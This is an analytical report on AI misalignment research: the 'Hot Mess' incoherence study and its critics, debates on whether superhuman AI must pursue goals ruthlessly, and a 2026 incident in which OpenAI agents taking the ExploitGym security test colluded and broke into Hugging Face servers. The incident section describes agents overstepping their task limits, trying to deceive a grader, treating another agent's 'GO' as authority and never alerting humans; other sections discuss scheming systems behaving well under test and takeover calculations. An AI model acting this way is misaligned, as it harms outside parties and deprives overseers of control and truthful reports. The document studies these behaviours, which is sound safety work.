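| Squared bias | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Total error | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Incoherence | 25% | 67% |

In this made-up example, the larger model has a quarter of the smaller model's error, and its answers vary less from run to run. Its incoherence is higher only because its consistent errors shrank even more than that variation did. Calling it "more incoherent" would probably make people think it was less reliable.

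Results for other model families were mixed too. Google's Gemma 3 became more incoherent with size on the hardest MMLU questions, but Meta's Llama 3 did not. Reasoning length predicted incoherence better than size did. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of very different sizes had nearly the same incoherence at the same reasoning length.

### Training networks to imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also tried to measure directly whether a network learns the right objective before it learns to pursue it reliably. Their simple test problem was to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface in four dimensions that curves 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another. A hand-written optimiser produced 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each. They then trained small networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to read a position as a string of digits and predict the optimiser's next step.

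In the test, each network started from 4,096 different points and followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps. The larger networks got closer to the bottom, and their bias fell much faster with size than their variance did. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the networks learn the correct objective faster than they learn to carry out long sequences of steps.

The experiment's design makes this conclusion doubtful. The networks always took their most probable prediction, so a second run from the same starting point would have been identical. "Variance" here was the spread between runs from different starting points, while for the language models it was the spread between repeated runs of one task. If the starting points surround the bottom evenly, the end points of a network that never moved would average out at the bottom. The network would show almost no bias and nearly 100% incoherence,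 even though it had learned no objective.

The networks also had little opportunity to learn a wrong aim. Every example in their training data came from an optimiser heading for the right place, with no misleading coincidence like the coin that always lay at the end of the level. The experiment shows that larger networks can follow a path for longer before their errors make them stray from it, but it is much weaker evidence about whether training on an ambiguous objective gives a system the right goal.

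### Why scatter might grow

Hägele and colleagues did not investigate the cause of the pattern, but they offered two reasons to expect it. One is that a language model is a dynamical system, a process in which each state leads to the next, and almost no such systems optimise a fixed objective. The other is that random errors add up over a long run unless something corrects them.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a forum essay from February 2026, used a reply written by Claude Opus 4.5 to answer the argument about dynamical systems. The reply was that systems that write grammatical English are, like optimisers, a vanishingly small share of all dynamical systems, yet training finds them because it does not pick systems at random. One of the researchers agreed and said this was the point, since almost any useful property takes work to instil. If so, the argument gives no reason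 to expect optimising to be harder to instil than other useful properties, and companies are working hard on agents that can pursue long tasks.

The argument about accumulation is incomplete because consistent errors also accumulate, and do so faster. Suppose each step adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, plus a drift of 0.1 that is the same in every run. After *n* steps, the variance is *n* and the squared bias is (0.1*n*)².

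| Steps | Variance | Squared bias | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 6.25 | 80% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 400 | 400 | 1,600 | 20% |

Incoherence falls with length here, whereas it rose in the experiments. It would stay high if half the runs drifted steadily one way and half the other, because the average would be correct and all the error would count as variance, even though no single run had wavered. Rising incoherence is therefore compatible with agents that settle on a mistaken course early and stick to it, as the vending-machine agent did when it insisted that its business had closed.

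### What the critics disputed

The essay objected mainly to the word "incoherence", which the paper defines as the share of error that comes from variance. Readers expect the word to describe a muddled system that gets in its own way. Under the paper's definition, a broken model that gives the same output whatever the input is perfectly coherent, while a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfectly incoherent. The critic asked why the second model's incoherence should reassure anyone that it won't pursue goals contrary to their interests.

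One of the researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion and said a more precise name would be "cross-sample error-consistency". He listed other kinds of coherence the team had not studied, including how few errors a model makes and whether its errors within a single run are related. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence". In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues list the limits of their method. A heading that said scale does not imply "supercoherence" now refers only to errors.

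These changes improved the terminology more than the conclusion. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, still suggests that future systems are "less likely to exhibit consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal". That claim goes beyond the experiments, which measured the split between consistent and inconsistent errors on tasks with known answers.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* also objected to the claim that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". It said that incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most of the experiments. Even Gemma 3, one of the exceptions, became less incoherent with size on four of the five groups of MMLU questions. A researcher on the "Hot Mess" paper replied that two of its three main lines of evidence pointed clearly towards more incoherence. Those two were the 2023 survey and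 the networks that imitated an optimiser. But the third, the only one that tested language models, had mixed results.

The researcher added that he would trust trends measured in existing models over thought experiments about superintelligence. That is reasonable when a trend is steady, as it is for the loss of language models, but here the direction changes with the difficulty of the questions. Someone extrapolating to a much more capable model therefore has to decide which questions will be hard for it, since an MMLU question that is hard for a model with 32 billion parameters may be easy for its successors.

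A defender of the paper in the comments, apparently David Johnston, explained its link to AI risk, which the paper had left vague. If training produces a general ability to get things done but only loosely determines what the system uses it for, the system would find the best way to reach its goal. It should therefore fail in the same way each time, as agents in goal misgeneralisation experiments do. If very capable models instead failed inconsistently, that would be evidence against this account. Johnston thought the paper's evidence that models fail through confusion rather than scheming was extremely weak, but he welcomed a way to study the question.

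His reasoning is sound for a system that has the same goal in every run. But a kludge might pursue different narrow aims after different prompts, and the scatter would then come from several wrong aims, each competently pursued. Random choices early in a run could have a similar effect. Researchers would have to read the runs as well as score them to tell such scatter apart from blundering.

### What scattered failures mean for risk

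Inconsistency makes some dangers less likely. For example, copies of a model are less likely to conspire if their aims change from run to run. Suppose a harmful plan needs ten separate runs to work toward the same goal. If each run has a 30% chance of doing so, all ten will do so about six times in a million, but if each has a 95% chance, all ten will do so about 60% of the time.

Scattered errors are also easier to catch. If three copies of a model answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 10% of the time independently, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. Voting doesn't help if all three make the same mistake. Developers could have several runs check a decision that can wait, such as whether to approve a change to a program.

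Random failures can still do a lot of damage. Hägele and colleagues compare them to industrial accidents and imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power station but gets distracted by French poetry while the reactor melts down. The number of these accidents depends on the total error and on how widely people use the system. In the earlier example, the larger model's total error was a quarter of the smaller model's, but if companies responded by giving it ten times as much work, it would make two and a half times as many errors.

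The ratio is least informative about rare events. Suppose a model does what its users want in 999 runs out of 1,000, and in the remaining run competently carries out a harmful plan from start to finish. If safe runs score 1 and the harmful run scores 0, the model's incoherence is 99.9%, because the harmful run differs from the average. The measure would therefore count a competently executed plan as random error. Thirty samples would have about a 3% chance of including a harmful run, while a million runs in ordinary use would include about a thousand of them.

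A scheming system would be harder still to detect. One of the researchers said that their framework covers scheming, since a system that consistently works towards an unwanted outcome has high bias. That is true if the measurement includes times when the system acts on its plan. A schemer that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would show only its ordinary mistakes, which might be as inconsistent as any other system's.

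As of October 2026, no published follow-up appears to apply the same measure to newer models. The models in the paper are more than a year old, and agents now work on much longer tasks. A more informative study would run such agents repeatedly on one long job and record which aim the agent pursued in each run, whether it kept to that aim, and how much harm resulted. Without such a study, the finding about length gives reason to expect varied failures on long tasks, but it doesn't rule out failures in which an agent persistently pursues a wrong aim.

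Hägele and colleagues expect one kind of consistent failure to become more important. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the designers intended. They thought their own tasks had well-stated objectives, so the second part hardly mattered there. Where the objective is badly stated, they worry that greater capability will shrink the variance and the model's own departures towards zero, leaving the designers' mistake as the main source of error.

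## Whether superhuman work requires ruthless pursuit of goals, 2024 to 2026

Today's agents get confused, give up and sometimes hold back. Some researchers expect future systems to stop doing this however developers train them, because systems that still did it could not do the work people will want from them. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (2024) makes this case at length for AI that could cure cancer or carry out a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

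### Long projects full of surprises

People can only describe such a project by its result, because nobody knows the steps yet. The obstacles will be varied and mostly unforeseen, so a system can't store a response to each. It has to work out responses as it goes, choosing ones that still lead to the result. The 2024 work calls such a system approximately consequentialist, meaning that it mostly chooses actions for their outcomes. Hubinger and colleagues had similarly suggested in 2019 that varied tasks favour systems that search.

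It separates goals about outcomes from constraints on conduct by using mutual information. I(*X*; *Y* | *Z*) measures how much *X* tells an observer about *Y* once the observer knows *Z*. Let *a* stand for a system's early actions, *s*₀ for the state of the world while it takes them, and *s* for the state of the world later. For some very small number ε,

goal *g* about outcomes: I(*a*; *g* | *s*) ≤ ε

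constraint *c* on conduct: I(*s*; *c* | *a*, *s*₀) ≤ ε

Suppose a coding agent must write a working program without editing the test file. A reviewer can tell whether the program works by inspecting it, and a log of the agent's edits adds nothing to that judgment. The log is enough to tell whether the agent edited the test file, regardless of what happens later.

Long projects put heavy pressure on an agent that tends to give up. Here is how often an agent would finish a project with 1,000 obstacles if it had a fixed chance of abandoning the project at each one:

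| Chance of giving up at each obstacle | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 90% |

Developers who train for such projects will therefore select for persistence. It is less clear that they will select for ruthlessness, because an agent can refuse a harmful method without giving up. Suppose ten of the obstacles have a tempting but forbidden solution, and each also has a 90% chance of having a permitted one. An agent that refuses every forbidden solution gets past all ten about 35% of the time. This is a serious disadvantage against an agent willing to use forbidden solutions, though the disadvantage is smaller if the first agent can ask a person for help.

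The 2024 work does not claim that capable systems must act "by any means necessary". It allows that they may have constraints, but expects many of these to fail as the systems become more capable. *Without fundamental advances* gives three hypothetical cases:

- Designers train a chess program to prefer moves that keep its bishops far apart. With more search, the program finds wins that break the pattern, and the search overrides the preference.
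- Trainers punish a money-making AI for stealing from bank accounts. It learns a reflex that blocks actions resembling theft, but no respect for the law, and later employs someone else to do the stealing.
- Trainers penalise a puzzle-solving AI for hacking the program that checks its solutions. It comes to believe that hacking doesn't work, and starts hacking once it discovers that it does.

Each system is unwilling to do some things, which looks like good character, but this unwillingness disappears with more thought or knowledge. A chess program, in contrast, never makes an illegal move, no matter how deeply it searches, because the rules determine which moves it considers. So a system can pursue an outcome very hard and still keep a constraint, if the constraint limits the search rather than being one more preference that the search can outweigh. But nobody can write "do no harm" as precisely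 as the rules of chess, and gradient descent might produce either kind of constraint.

*Without fundamental advances* considers whether people could stay in control of an AI by giving it short tasks, using the example of an assistant that does four hours' worth of human work per request. To make research 30 times faster, someone who works 12 hours a day would have to direct 360 hours of work a day. That is 90 requests, or one every eight minutes, which leaves no time to understand the answers. If the assistant forgot everything between requests, it would spend each request catching up. If it remembered, it could learn and plan over much longer periods, so the short tasks would offer little protection.

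This argument is convincing for a 30-fold speed-up. With a threefold speed-up, the researcher would have 80 minutes per request, which might be enough for many kinds of work. The pressure to remove human checks therefore depends on how large a speed-up people insist on.

A co-author later reviewed the argument and stood by it, but would now emphasize accurate beliefs more than types of goals. A system that does new science has to keep learning, and its training does not determine how it will change as it learns. This version is harder to dismiss because an AI can lose a restraint that rested on a false belief without becoming more devoted to its goal.

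### Byrnes's argument

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes reaches a more extreme conclusion about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any person. He expects that unless someone invents new safety techniques, such a system will lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves its aims, and will not care who dies.

Byrnes argues that a system acting at random would never build up a company or found a new science, so something has to explain how it finds the right actions. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. One is imitation, in which a system learns to predict what a skilled person would do and then does it. The other is consequentialism, in which a system has certain outcomes as goals and searches for actions that bring them about. He believes language models get almost all their ability from imitating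 people in pretraining, and that most of them aren't ruthless because most people aren't.

Byrnes's next premise is that imitation cannot go far beyond human data. Humanity invented language, science and industry without anyone supplying the training data. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and doubts that they would produce anything comparable. In his view, a model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but it can't imitate the learning in between well enough to invent a new branch itself. A model that proved one new theorem would not refute this, because the claim is about progress that keeps building on itself with no human input.

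Searching for outcomes has no such limit. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, cites AlphaGo Zero, which started out knowing nothing about the board game Go and far surpassed every human player in three days without seeing a human game. Go is unusually well suited to this method, though, because its rules are exact, a program can play itself millions of times, and the winner is always clear.

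The last premise is that search is ruthless unless designers prevent it. Byrnes gives the example of an AI with the innocent-sounding objective "it's good if the human is happy". An AI that optimises hard for this would make the human's happiness as probable as possible, for example by forcibly drugging them. Similarly, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

Suppose an AI estimates that cooking dinner has a 70% chance of making someone happy, listening to their worries 80%, and drugging them 99%. An AI that accepts the first plan above 75% listens, while one that maximises the chance of happiness drugs them. If the maximiser also subtracts 30 points for acting without consent, drugging scores 69 and it listens instead. But an AI that searches harder might find a way to pressure the person into agreeing to the drugs, which could score 99 again, so the designers would have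 to anticipate this too.

Byrnes concludes that there are two routes to superintelligence, both dangerous. If language models keep relying on imitation, they will never become superintelligent, and researchers will eventually build another kind of AI that does. Otherwise, someone will work out how to make language models draw fully on consequentialism. He thinks another kind of AI is the more likely route. The kind he studies resembles the human brain, in that it learns to predict what its actions will lead to and how good that will be, and uses those predictions to plan.

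The obvious objection to the claim that superhuman work requires ruthlessness is that humans pursue outcomes well enough to build civilisations, and most of them are not sociopaths. Byrnes attributes most people's lack of ruthlessness to social instincts that evolved, and thinks an equivalent for AI probably exists, although nobody has found it. So on his account, superhuman work does not require ruthlessness. He still predicts ruthless AI because developers are much more interested in making these systems powerful than in working out how to make them kind.

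### Are there only two sources of ability?

Several readers asked how Byrnes knew his list was complete. He answered that conventional programming can also do impressive things but won't lead to superintelligence, and that if another promising approach existed, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. This is some evidence that the list is complete, but it can't rule out an approach nobody has thought of.

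Protein structure prediction is already a partial exception. *The Problem* notes that AI overtook human experts at it as abruptly as it did at Go. The networks learned mainly from structures that scientists had measured, so they imitated nature rather than people, and they did not plan how to achieve any outcome. Byrnes could reply that such a network doesn't run a research programme, since people decide what to ask it and what to do with the answers. That seems right, but it means his list covers only systems that work on their own. People using powerful predictors might do some superhuman work without any ruthless agent.

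One commenter suggested that a model could think for a long time, produce excellent work, and then train on that work. Byrnes expects mistakes to accumulate, because a model that trains on its own errors becomes more confident in them. If every round of training corrupted 1% of the model's remaining sound knowledge and nothing repaired it, about 63% would be corrupted after 100 rounds. The same commenter also suggested using conventional programs that call language models for individual steps. Byrnes replied that the new knowledge would then exist only in the models' notes. He compared this to inventing linear algebra with a series of people who each work for one hour and leave notes for the next. No one would have time to absorb the ideas well enough to add to them.

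A mechanism that checks new ideas could stop errors from accumulating. Byrnes says that any such mechanism would have to be based on consequences, and that a model that learned from it for long enough would end up ruthlessly maximising whatever the mechanism measured.

Byrnes infers what the trained system will be like from how it was trained, without enough argument. A proof checker accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones, so training on its outputs selects for results. But the trained model may be superb at proving theorems and still have no plans for the world outside mathematics. Alex Turner objected to the same inference in 2022. Byrnes has a better answer than most, because the agents he has in mind plan using their own predictions of reward, a case Turner's argument did not cover. The inference still needs support for language models that learn in other ways.

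Another commenter pointed out that a planning agent can only maximise its own internal estimate of how good things are, and that this estimate might track a concept such as obedience or keeping promises. But a long search could also find plans that score well only because the agent's picture of the world is wrong. That weakness would also make the agent fail at ordinary work, so developers have to fix it to make the agent useful, and the commenter hoped the same fix would make social goals more dependable. It might, but an agent can have a very accurate picture of the world and still misunderstand what people mean by obedience.

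### How much ability comes from reinforcement learning

If language models get their abilities from imitation, more reinforcement learning matters mainly for what it may add later. One commenter objected that developers now devote a growing share of training to reinforcement learning, so older findings may soon be out of date. Byrnes replied that a company could use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining and still have a model whose abilities came mostly from human text.

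Byrnes cites three 2025 papers in which Karan and Du, Venhoff and colleagues, and Yue and colleagues play down what reinforcement learning contributes. If a model could have produced the same answers before reinforcement learning, given enough samples or a clever enough sampling method, then the training made a rare success common but did not create a new ability. Making a success nearly certain takes about 10 bits of information if it originally occurs once in 1,000 attempts, and about 332 bits if it occurs once in 10^100. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's low estimate of how much information this training yields is also in line with Byrnes's view.

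One reader asked Byrnes whether he would change his mind if reinforcement learning came to dominate and models still weren't ruthless. He would not promise that, but he listed findings that would confuse him. He would definitely be confused by a model that had no pretraining and was not ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model stayed well behaved even after its written reasoning had drifted until it no longer resembled any language. And he might be confused if well-behaved models produced results with a probability of around 1 in 10^100 before reinforcement learning.

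The last of these is a weak test. If a solution has 50 steps and a pretrained model gets each step right 1% of the time, the model's chance of producing the whole solution is 1 in 10^100. If training on shorter problems raises each step to 99%, the chance becomes about 61%. The model could already do each step occasionally before this training, so it might have kept most of what it learned from people, including their restraint.

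The evidence on the other side mostly concerns behaviour. In the study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, training pushed o3 towards pleasing the grader over the user, and METR later caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating unusually often. These results suggest that reinforcement learning can change what a model aims at even if it adds little skill, though neither measures how much of the models' ability came from it. Where ability comes from may therefore matter less for today's models than Byrnes and his critics assume. The papers he cites also predate the agents of 2026, so they are poor evidence about how those agents got their skills.

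### Whether human restraint would last

A more optimistic commenter thought language models could become excellent scientists and entrepreneurs while keeping a decent character. Developers would train that character first and keep reinforcing it, and the commenter gave this better than even odds of working. Byrnes doubts that the character would survive if a system kept learning without limit, because new knowledge would require constant changes to the model's parameters. Eventually, nearly everything in the model would come from that later learning.

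If pretraining counts as one unit of learning and a system goes on to do 99 more, pretraining makes up 1% of the total. The commenter proposed mixing character training into the later learning. If it made up a tenth of every new unit, its share would stay near 10% however long the system ran. This would prevent dilution, but the influence of character training on the system could be larger or smaller than its share. Mixing it in also helps only if the training rewards good conduct rather than the appearance of it, which was the point of Byrnes's example about getting caught.

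Another commenter argued that ruthlessness may not be an advantage, because an agent that looks for chances to cheat could do worse than one that follows the rules if those chances are rare and the penalties are high. The commenter expected that pretending to care about friends while exploiting them would fail badly over a lifetime, because people are good at reading each other. Byrnes thinks it is easy to keep track of both a false story and a true one, since people do this whenever they discuss both the plot of a television drama and its actors. He suggests that lying tires most people emotionally but would not tire a sociopath.

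He also argued that a clever ruthless agent can copy an honest strategy whenever that works best. Training would then, at best, favour neither honest nor ruthless agents, and it would favour ruthless ones whenever cheating went unnoticed. By that reasoning, people who cared only about having many grandchildren should have displaced people who fall in love and get curious. Byrnes replied that evolution had no way to build such a specific drive into the brain, and that people plan too poorly to make good use of it. He doesn't expect either limit to protect us from superintelligent AI.

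The neutral case, where two motives earn the same reward, is less worrying than he suggests. The motive that starts out more common tends to become dominant, as it did in Geodesic's model, and a language model starts out with a great deal of human decency. The case where cheating goes unnoticed is much more worrying, and it has already happened, since METR's checks have missed cheats.

### Carlsmith's reply

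Strange or ruthless motives may still not be enough to cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that training will leave AI with a tangle of alien drives, that the world such an AI would most want would be worthless to people, and that a superintelligence would take over and create that world. Carlsmith, who was about to start work at Anthropic and wrote in a personal capacity, finds the alien drives plausible but not certain. Pretraining gives models human concepts such as honesty early on, and these could shape what the models come to want.

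He mainly argues that alien drives lead to catastrophe only if a system can take over and then optimises very hard for them. A system with perfectly human values and long-term goals would also have reasons to take over. So he thinks developers should aim for systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, which is easier than giving a system values that are safe to maximise.

Carlsmith lists what bears on a system's decision to go rogue: how much it wants the power, how averse it is to the methods, how much it fears failure, and how content it is with its best permitted option. One simple way to combine them, with *p* as the chance of success, is that the system makes the attempt if

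*p* × gain − (1 − *p*) × cost of failure − aversion to the method > value of the best permitted option

Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to a system, a failed one is worth −50, and the best permitted option is worth 30. If the system's aversion to attempting a takeover is 20, it will try once its chance of success exceeds two thirds. If the aversion is 80, it will never try, because even certain success would be worth only 20, less than the permitted option. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect assume that success is nearly certain, so fear of failure doesn't deter the system and even a little ambition is enough for it to try. Carlsmith thinks this assumption is wrong for systems of intermediate ability, whose opportunities developers can still restrict.

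The aversion in this calculation is to an action, not an outcome, so an agent that refuses to lie will refuse now even if it foresees that refusing will lead it to tell five lies later. Carlsmith compares such a rule to a filter. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action possible. Carlsmith also argues that a slightly wrong idea of a cat is usually good enough for recognising cats in unfamiliar photographs, but that producing the most cat-like image possible pushes the idea to an extreme where any error matters. By this reasoning, the AI in Byrnes's example would not drug anyone if it filtered out assault, even if its idea of assault differed a little from ours.

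He concedes that filters can fail. A system with many ways to take over needs only one that its aversions do not cover, so in the calculation above a single route with an aversion of 20 is enough, even if all the others have an aversion of 80. The weights are also hard to set. If the aversion to lying is too weak, a big enough prize outweighs it, but if it is too strong, the system may become so obsessed with avoiding any risk of lying that it does no useful work.

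Carlsmith agrees that people will want AI that stubbornly pursues results on projects lasting years. But he sees little commercial demand for AI that cares about the whole future of the universe, and a system could pursue a ten-year goal simply because it was instructed to. Persisting at an assigned task therefore need not involve wanting power, although a system told to make as much money as possible over ten years would still have some reason to resist being switched off.

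His optimism is mostly about intermediate systems, which he hopes will help people find safer ways to build stronger ones. He thinks relying on smarter-than-human AI with alien drives would be extremely dangerous, and he shares Yudkowsky and Soares's alarm that anyone might have to try it. He guesses that if the intermediate systems follow instructions about as reliably as current chatbots do, people could safely get an enormous amount of useful work from them. But they would do that work as agents on long, difficult research tasks, and o3 often cheated on METR's research tasks.

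## The Hugging Face attack and other agents that exceeded their tasks, 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents were supposed to be taking a security test. Without being told to, they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two accounts came out on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI reading what the agents had written. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises a longer technical report.

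### From a stuck agent to a break-in

The test was ExploitGym, which measures how well an AI system can exploit security flaws. Each agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a hidden string of text, which serves as the answer. Under the instructions, agents could use only the specified flaw, and any other route would count as failure. OpenAI had left off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

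Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The people who built the test estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

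From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. They shared a service for installing software. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used this service to leave a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

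Some of OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and about 700 took part in the attack. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Many of the agents, including the main organisers, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control ended their runs. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

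### A check that did not exist

Within hours of the first message, the agents had found a shortcut that gave them the answer to any task. They thought they couldn't use it, because they took the paper describing ExploitGym to mean that an automated grader would read the record of each run and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. Many also believed that seeing an answer obtained by the shortcut disqualified an agent, and they called such agents "poisoned". The agents spent the following days looking for ways to deceive the grader.

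OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, any agent could have got full marks by submitting the answer it already had. OpenAI concludes that none of this improved the agents' scores.

In this report's terms, that is a gap in ability, because the agents were trying to pass but were wrong about how to do it. A single-minded optimiser with accurate information would have submitted the answer by 9 July and stopped, cheating on a test but attacking nobody. The vending-machine agent gave up when it wrongly believed its business had closed, whereas these agents wrongly believed there was a strict grader and kept going for days. A factual mistake can therefore make an agent more persistent as well as less, and here it made the agents much more dangerous.

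Their mistake was understandable, and they could not easily correct it because an agent's run ended when it submitted an answer. An agent that thinks there is a 90% chance that the check exists would expect a 10% chance of passing if it submitted at once. If it has days of computing time left and sees no value in stopping, it may as well look for something better first.

That explains why the agents kept working, but it doesn't explain why they attacked a company. Wijk and colleagues traced the attack to the search for information about the grader. Agents hoped that private data on Hugging Face would include records of other systems taking the test, which might show how the grader worked. The investigators had an AI model sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Each agent could have several motives:

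| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, nearly all the agents were still trying to pass the test, but many had only a vague idea of how the attack would help. The agent that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that even failed attempts by others might contain something new. Another agent, which had organised much of the earlier work on deceiving the grader, asked others to look for a link between Hugging Face and the programs in the test. It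 seemed to lose interest when they found none.

The group was also badly organised at times. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. One announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Another wrote in its reasoning that the task had been a security exercise and that "we've diverged". A system that always took the best available action for one goal would not have drifted like this. Hundreds of agents could still do harm by attacking a company, even without a sensible plan.

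### Recognising a limit and crossing it

Wijk and colleagues found strong evidence that agents knew they were doing something unintended, and found no case in which an agent decided that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. Some agents considered whether the attack was ethical and joined anyway. One noted that attacking outside systems went beyond the intended scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

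Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, the investigators found that more than 90% quickly joined in. At least one refused outright after concluding that another agent was doing something malicious. OpenAI quotes others that walked away, including one that wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." Nobody knows how many agents refused on principle, because the investigators searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this kind of reasoning.

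Other agents held back from particular actions. One had obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to do either because the ethical risk was too great, but it kept investigating with stolen login details. Another had gained access to an email account and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for permission to see it. It suggested this to the group but dropped the idea after a second agent objected that it would be manipulating a real person.

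It is strange that agents would break into a company's servers but not send a polite email. This would make sense if training had taught them to avoid actions that look like manipulating people, but not to respect other people's property in general. *Without fundamental advances* describes an AI that similarly learns a reflex against anything resembling theft and later gets someone else to steal. The agents' behaviour also fits a kludge better than a single-minded optimiser, which would have sent the email if doing so improved its odds of success at all.

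Like the filters that Carlsmith described, these limits led agents to rule out an action instead of weighing its benefits. But agents abandoned some of them under very little pressure. OpenAI describes an agent that was going to run code on Hugging Face's system but paused when it recognised that its instructions covered only the test program. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, although the other agent had no more authority than it did.

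No agent told a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so, but none of them tried. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, or that they had no way to reach anyone. In the impossible coding tasks, GPT-5 cheated far less when it could hand the task to a person. The security agents didn't have that option, which may partly explain their persistence. However, they could always have submitted nothing or admitted failure, and OpenAI found that they rarely gave up.

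### Agents that risked their own tasks

Surprisingly, many agents risked their own success to help the others. They volunteered for experiments that might crash their own runs because the group wanted to know what would happen. In one early case, an agent accepted a request to run such an experiment, announced it and never reported back. The others warned everyone not to repeat it.

One agent promised to take part in an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. It gave in after another agent reminded it that it was already "poisoned", so it had no score to lose, and said the result would save hundreds of others. A third agent, which had a great deal of computing time left, concluded that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and that sacrifice was rational.

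Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and that an experiment would end its run but raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. The others would gain three passes on average, so an agent that cares equally about everyone's score should agree to the experiment. An agent that cares only about its own score should refuse, because it would lose its 2% chance and get nothing in return. The volunteers often reasoned as if everyone's score counted equally, so they were not pure reward-seekers in Mallen's sense.

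OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate with other agents, and this training could have produced a general habit of helping. Most agents took whatever job was open without much thought about whether it would benefit them. A more complicated possibility is that they were influence-seekers. Most were copies of one model, so a system that wanted its own way of behaving to survive would have a reason to help its copies succeed.

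At least one agent put its own result ahead of the group. The agent that originally proposed gathering information about the grader prepared a riskier experiment for the end of its own run, but removed it minutes before submitting. It estimated that the experiment had more than a 10% chance of spoiling its result and would help in fewer than 5% of cases. This choice happened to be better for everybody, because there was no strict grader to study. Some of the "poisoned" volunteers may have given up a pass by not submitting their answers.

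### What training had rewarded

The independent investigation did not cover how training produced this behaviour. The evidence about causes comes mainly from OpenAI, which knows the most about its own training but has an interest in how people explain the incident.

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the other 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be highly persistent and diligent. OpenAI also found that tampering and rule-breaking had earned reward during training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it, and received a high reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine it was running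 on, changed the time, and received its reward.

OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the internal model and found that this kind of probing had become more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents passing each other data, rose sharply. The two-action model from the discussion of slack predicts this pattern when cheating is rewarded.

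Some of the training tasks were impossible by accident. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked documents that it could not open because it had no internet access. It kept looking for a workaround and tried to reach the internet through the shared software service. Four days later, an agent that lacked a file left a note on the same service asking other agents for it. Other agents later found such notes and added their own. OpenAI states that the internal model trained during this period, when the unauthorised message board and internet access were both available. The model had therefore probably practised some of what it did in July.

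This is good evidence that training rewarded the wrong things, another case of a misstated objective, but not that the developers trained too hard. A longer run that rewarded agents for reporting a missing file would have strengthened that habit instead. OpenAI now plans to reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely, which would change what training rewards without making it less intensive. However, the evidence comes from a search that OpenAI improved after it knew what to look for, and nobody has retrained the same model without the faulty tasks to see whether the behaviour disappears.

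OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. OpenAI describes agents turning to more out-of-bounds methods over time, but some increase would happen even if they became no more reckless, because longer runs give them more time to find the board. If each agent had a constant 1% chance of finding it per hour, about 10% would find it within 10 hours and 63% within 100 hours.

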